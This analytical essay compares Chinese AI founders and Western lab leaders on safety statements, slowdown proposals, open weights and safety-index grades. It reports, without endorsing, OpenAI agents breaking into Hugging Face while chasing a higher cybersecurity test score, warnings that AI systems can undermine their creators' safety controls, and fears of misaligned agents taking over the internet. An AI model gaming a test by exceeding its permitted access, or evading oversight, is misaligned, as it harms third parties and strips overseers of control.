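Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao started IDAIS in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists who signed at the first four meetings.

| Meeting | Main demand | Signatories from the seven startups |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance | None |
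| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines, including a ban on AI that can replicate or improve itself autonomously, seek power or deceive its creators | Zhang Peng, Zhipu |
| Venice, September 2024 | Treating AI safety as a global public good, with emergency agreements and ways to verify safety claims | Tang Jie, Zhipu |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety checks by developers and international red lines whose observance others can verify | Zhu Yibo, StepFun |
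| London, April 2026 | Joint action by governments against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Unclear |

Most of the Chinese signatories are academics, so their views are not necessarily those of the startups. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang have signed every statement. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, now runs a Tsinghua research institute. Tang is harder to classify because he is both a Tsinghua professor and Zhipu's founder. IDAIS lists him as a professor and as the company's chief scientist.

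Zhang Peng of Zhipu signed the Beijing statement. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* found this notable because he had not previously expressed major concern about frontier risks. It also noted that the statement had no binding requirements, so signing it did not commit Zhipu to any particular measure.

Even so, Zhang's signature is now in tension with Zhipu's work. He endorsed a ban on developing AI that can improve itself autonomously, and the company is putting most of its September 2026 fundraising into recursive self-improvement. Zhipu could fairly reply that its current work is not autonomous because people still supervise it, but that will be much harder to argue if the company achieves Tang's aim of "full self-training".

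Tang signed the Venice statement, which called for research into ways of checking whether developers' safety claims are true. Two years later, he promised a ten-billion-scale investment in interpretability but gave outsiders no way to check it.

In Shanghai, the scientists warned that some AI systems already had the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' safety controls. Zhu's signature is the best available evidence that anyone senior at StepFun takes loss of control seriously. It is not enough to attribute his view to the founder, Jiang Daxin, and StepFun itself has signed neither company pledge.

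Wei Kai and Hu Naying, two CAICT officials who hold senior posts in the AIIA, also signed the Shanghai statement. So people close to the Chinese pledge knew the idea of red lines well and supported it in principle. The meeting ended on 25 July, yet the revised commitments that CAICT released the next day contained no red lines. This fits Singer's suggestion that the obstacle was political, though the two officials may have had no say in the final text.

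The London statement deals most directly with the startups' business. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces it in full. The scientists predicted that within a year, people with very limited resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write these into a legal agreement rather than rely on voluntary promises alone. They said delay was particularly important for open weights because nobody can undo their release.

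This seriously challenges Tang's argument that openness brings safety. Outsiders may well find faults in an open model, but by then the people who want to misuse it have a copy too. For open models, the scientists recommended removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, which they thought could slow its spread but would not be a lasting solution by itself. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang among the signatories and mentions no startup founder.

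The founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Baichuan and 01.AI did not sign any of the first four statements. Their absence means little, because each statement has only about 20 to 30 signatories, most of them professors or policy experts. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign any of the four either.

### The Superintelligence Statement

The Superintelligence Statement asks for much more than the industry pledges do. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, so a company could not satisfy the statement by passing its own safety tests.

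The Future of Life Institute, the American organisation behind the statement, checked who had signed it at eight large AI developers and found that Zhang Peng was the only company leader who had. Six employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed, but nobody from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba's cloud business had. The check covered only two of the seven startups, so it doesn't show whether Yan Junjie, Yang Zhilin or the others signed.

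Zhang's reasons for signing are unclear, but he probably has some real concern about where the technology is going. His signature at Beijing is consistent with his comments at Seoul, and he signed within the three months before Zhipu sold shares to the public, when most chief executives would avoid calling for a ban on their industry's most ambitious product. Self-interest could also have played a part, since no government was about to impose the ban, and a ban would have hurt the American companies ahead of Zhipu more than it hurt Zhipu. However, the leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba, which were in much the same position, did not sign.

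It is much less clear what this means for Zhipu. Zhang signed as an individual, and nine months later Tang told the whole company in a letter that superintelligence was inevitable and that Zhipu would pursue it. The two positions might be compatible if Tang meant to wait for the scientific consensus and public support that Zhang had asked for, but his letter included no such condition. Most people would already consider what Tang calls AGI to be superintelligence, so the ban Zhang endorsed would cover Zhipu's central goal as well as whatever it hopes to build afterwards.

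## How the founders differ from Western laboratory leaders

By the end of 2026, the heads of the three leading Western laboratories, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, had all said they might support slowing or pausing AI development. The seven Chinese founders have mostly left the subject to officials and academics. The companies differ less in what they are building. Zhipu, Anthropic and OpenAI are all trying to automate AI research, and leaders of all three have acknowledged that this could be dangerous.

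### Should development slow down?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) said the company expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. That month, Altman and Pachocki's *Built for broad benefit* (2026) called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed. Hassabis has also said he would support a pause, but none of the companies offered to stop first. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), their offers all depend on well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical terms that others can verify.

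There is a serious argument for those conditions. Favaro and Clark think a laboratory pausing alone would mostly change which laboratory leads. A joint pause would need a way to detect cheating, and training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. It would also need rules for what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides, and nobody has written those rules.

That summer, OpenAI agents trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The breach forced OpenAI to pause training, and Altman said afterwards that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, was still on hold in late August,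 according to The Rundown AI (2026). The pause is better evidence of concern about safety than any essay, because a company loses time against its rivals while a training run is idle.

Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and more than 1,200 laboratory employees had signed a July statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Amodei (2026) went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet. He argued that even a year or two of extra time would be valuable now, because researchers could learn little about dangerous AI from the weak models of 2023 but can learn much more from today's.

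Amodei said that pacing does not mean halting. In November, he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In December, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026), he backed a pause if it came with a verifiable global freeze that included China. These positions are compatible if he doubts that the condition will ever be met, but in that case he gives up little by making the offer.

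The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached their red lines, and that some now make pausing conditional on what competitors do. The companies can fairly reply that stopping alone might let a more reckless developer take the lead. Still, unlike the old pledges, the new offers apply only if rivals in at least two hostile countries reach a deal.

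China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). In the essay, Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiang had a point, since Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time without sacrificing that lead, which is an unattractive offer to a company that is behind.

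Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from Chinese state media, accused the American companies of trying to protect their market dominance, citing their continued expansion of computing power and preparations to sell shares. Commercial interest may be part of their motive, but that does not show that the danger is imaginary. The same argument would also apply to Zhipu, which raised billions of dollars for self-improving AI that month.

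It is unclear whether any of the seven founders has replied to the slowdown calls. The most detailed Chinese replies came from two senior scientists at a Hong Kong forum, described by Kanchwala in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (2026). Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese AI strategy institute, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He pointed to civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist. But aviation regulators also ground aircraft, so the comparison also supports a power to stop AI development, which Gong did not ask for.

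Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount", but he would restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. His position is close to Amodei's November proposal for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Gao's restrictions might also apply to Tang Jie's planned models that rewrite their own code, if a regulator thought such models could change their goals too.

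The founders' earlier remarks differ too much to represent a single Chinese position. Yang Zhilin and Tang both want to continue developing AI, though Tang also wants more safety research. The conditional ban on superintelligence that Zhang Peng endorsed is stricter than anything Amodei, Altman or Hassabis has offered, because it does not depend on other companies agreeing.

The US Treasury's position is that America can't pause because "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). One could test this directly by asking Tang, Liang Wenfeng and the others whether they would stop on the terms Anthropic described, and what inspections they would accept. A clear yes would undermine the Treasury's argument, but a refusal would be harder to interpret because a founder could not easily accept in public a plan that Beijing had just condemned.

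### Who should set the limits?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each set their own limits in a published safety framework, while Zhipu and DeepSeek mostly leave this to the state. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticized this, writing that deferring entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for surviving highly advanced AI. They made the same criticism of Alibaba.

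A legal requirement may be worth more than a voluntary promise, because a company can change its own promises. A Chinese developer that skips registration cannot legally open its chatbot to the public. An American laboratory that no longer wants to keep its pledge to pause can revise its framework, and four companies have recently done something like this. Stuart Russell, one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, said that companies were now planning to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe. A voluntary framework therefore seems a poor choice as the main sign of a responsible company.

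But this defence works only if the law covers the danger, and Chinese registration is mostly about the content of public models. A developer could follow every binding rule and still have no plan for an AI system that helps to build its successor and resists correction. The charge of passivity is therefore mostly right about loss of control, though it would be unfair about how Chinese companies handle banned content. The charge would also weaken if China's planned AI law covered development as well as release. Beijing said in May that it was speeding up work on that law, Kanchwala reported.

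The Western leaders also want outsiders to help judge their models. Amodei now proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access much like an employee's. Anthropic has already voluntarily given some evaluators this access. Tang's interpretability plan includes no such outside check.

The US government has also overruled a company. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June, the Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days, citing national security. The two systems therefore differ less than a contrast between self-regulation and state control suggests. The clearest remaining difference is that Amodei argues publicly for the rules he wants, while the Chinese founders rarely do.

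The founders may be making their case to regulators in private. Chinese companies help draft technical standards, and a founder who wanted tougher rules would probably find that more useful than writing an essay. Records of what Zhipu or DeepSeek asked regulators for would show whether the founders' deference is passivity. It would also help to know whether a Chinese regulator has ever held back a model because of its capabilities rather than the content it might produce.

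### Are open weights safer?

Tang argues that openness exposes faults and stops a few people from controlling frontier AI, while critics reply that nobody can recall released weights. The order suspending Fable 5 could work because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. If Zhipu discovered a severe flaw in its open model GLM-5.2, it could switch off its own service and publish a warning, but every existing copy would go on working. Chinese regulators would face the same limit.

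But the order also showed that Tang is right about dependence. One government's decision forced customers who had built on Fable 5 to stop using it, and foreign customers had no vote in that decision. A hospital in Brazil or a bank in Indonesia could reasonably prefer a slightly weaker model that nobody can withdraw.

Altman makes a version of Tang's argument about power. He and Pachocki wrote that the safer future is one in which many people share power, and they promised everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", but did not promise them the weights. A company that offers wide access through its own service can watch for misuse and fix mistakes, but it also keeps the power to change its terms or cut people off.

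The balance between these considerations depends on how dangerous the model is. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for them, some at a cost of under $50 a run. Anthropic first gave Mythos to selected defenders, and reported that they soon had more than ten thousand serious flaws to deal with and that fixing them had become slower than finding them. If a company had published the weights of such a model on the first day, attackers could have exploited those flaws while defenders were still fixing them. If Tang is right about when China will match Mythos, Zhipu may face this problem very soon.

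Releasing the weights of weaker models probably does more good than harm, because many researchers benefit and the models can give only limited help with dangerous tasks. The founders' argument for openness fails if they extend it to every model regardless of capability. None of them has publicly named a capability level at which they would keep the weights closed.

The Chinese government may decide for the founders how easily foreigners can obtain their models. In July 2026 it was weighing limits on overseas access, which could stop foreigners from easily obtaining future models but would not affect copies already abroad. Tang's argument would then also apply to his own government, since foreign users would depend on a decision in Beijing instead of one in Washington.

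A human uplift trial could settle much of this dispute. Researchers would give one group an open model with its safeguards removed, give another only existing tools, and measure how much further the first group got with a safe stand-in for a dangerous task. If the difference were tiny, the objection to releasing that model would be weak. The Future of Life Institute considers whether companies run such trials when it grades their risk assessment, and Zhipu and DeepSeek both got an F in that category.

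### Do deeds match words?

The AI Safety Index is the broadest comparison of what these companies do. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected public documents and sent each company a 35-question survey. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators across six domains, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the domains to get an overall score from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

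| Company | Score | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | Yes |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | D- | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | No |
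| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

In the index, the three leading laboratories scored well above Zhipu and DeepSeek, but Zhipu scored higher than two Western companies, Elon Musk's xAI and France's Mistral. On existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI at or above human level, Anthropic and OpenAI got only a D+. The reviewers judged their work better than Zhipu's but found no plan that was close to adequate.

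The index has weaknesses as a guide to conduct. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the subject it is grading. One indicator measures whether a company endorsed the Superintelligence Statement, which the institute organised, and another whether it answered the institute's own survey. The expert reviewers are independent, however, and include Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing. The institute also gave them a guide to Chinese regulation so that they would not judge every company by Western habits.

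A bigger problem is that the index mostly measures what companies disclose. The institute admits it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. DeepSeek reportedly tests for frontier risks in private, so its F for risk assessment shows that outsiders have little reason to trust it, but not that it skips the tests. The index also leaves out five of the seven startups, and its evidence predates Tang's July letter and OpenAI's decision to halt training after the Hugging Face breach.

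It is unclear whether Zhipu has published a safety framework. The institute's 2025 record of the Seoul commitments listed one as published, but its 2026 index states that the company has none. The 2026 reviewers ask Zhipu for a "full" framework, so the institute may have counted an earlier document that they considered too thin, but this is a guess. The reviewers used identical wording for Alibaba and DeepSeek, so it may not reflect a close look at Zhipu. Zhipu's D- grade does not settle the question either, because Alibaba got the same grade.

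The conflict remains unresolved, but a document from Zhipu that names its thresholds and what happens when a model reaches them would settle it. If no such document exists, Zhipu has missed the February 2025 deadline it accepted in Seoul by well over a year. MiniMax and 01.AI made the same promise, and it is unclear whether either has published a framework.

Western leaders' actions do not always match their statements either. The reviewers found that reassuring messages from the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were inconsistent with their companies' commercial behavior and with what they wanted from legislators. Altman and Pachocki called for the ability to slow AI down in the same document that made an automated AI researcher one of OpenAI's three main goals. There is much the same tension in Tang's combination of "extreme safety governance" and full self-training.

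OpenAI still has an advantage over Zhipu on this question because it has stopped something important at least once, when it halted a training run. The comparable test for Zhipu is whether it ever pauses self-training. People would learn much more from spending figures for both kinds of work and access for outside evaluators than from another letter.

### AGI without superintelligence?

Jacquesthibs explains the founders' relative calm by saying that Chinese companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. This does not fit Zhipu, and it may be wrong about DeepSeek too. DeepSeek's models had fallen out of the top ten when the Future of Life Institute chose companies for the index, but the institute kept DeepSeek in because of its "sustained investment toward superintelligence-level research". That is the institute's judgement and not a statement by Liang, but it is hard to reconcile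 with the idea that DeepSeek sees human-level AI as the endpoint.

The explanation is more plausible for MiniMax and 01.AI, whose founders have talked mainly about AGI as a product or a change in how people work. But the evidence is thin, since a founder can expect superintelligence and still prefer to talk to customers about next year's model. Interviewers could learn more by asking Yan Junjie and Kai-Fu Lee what they expect in the five years after AGI, and whether anyone at their companies is working on it.
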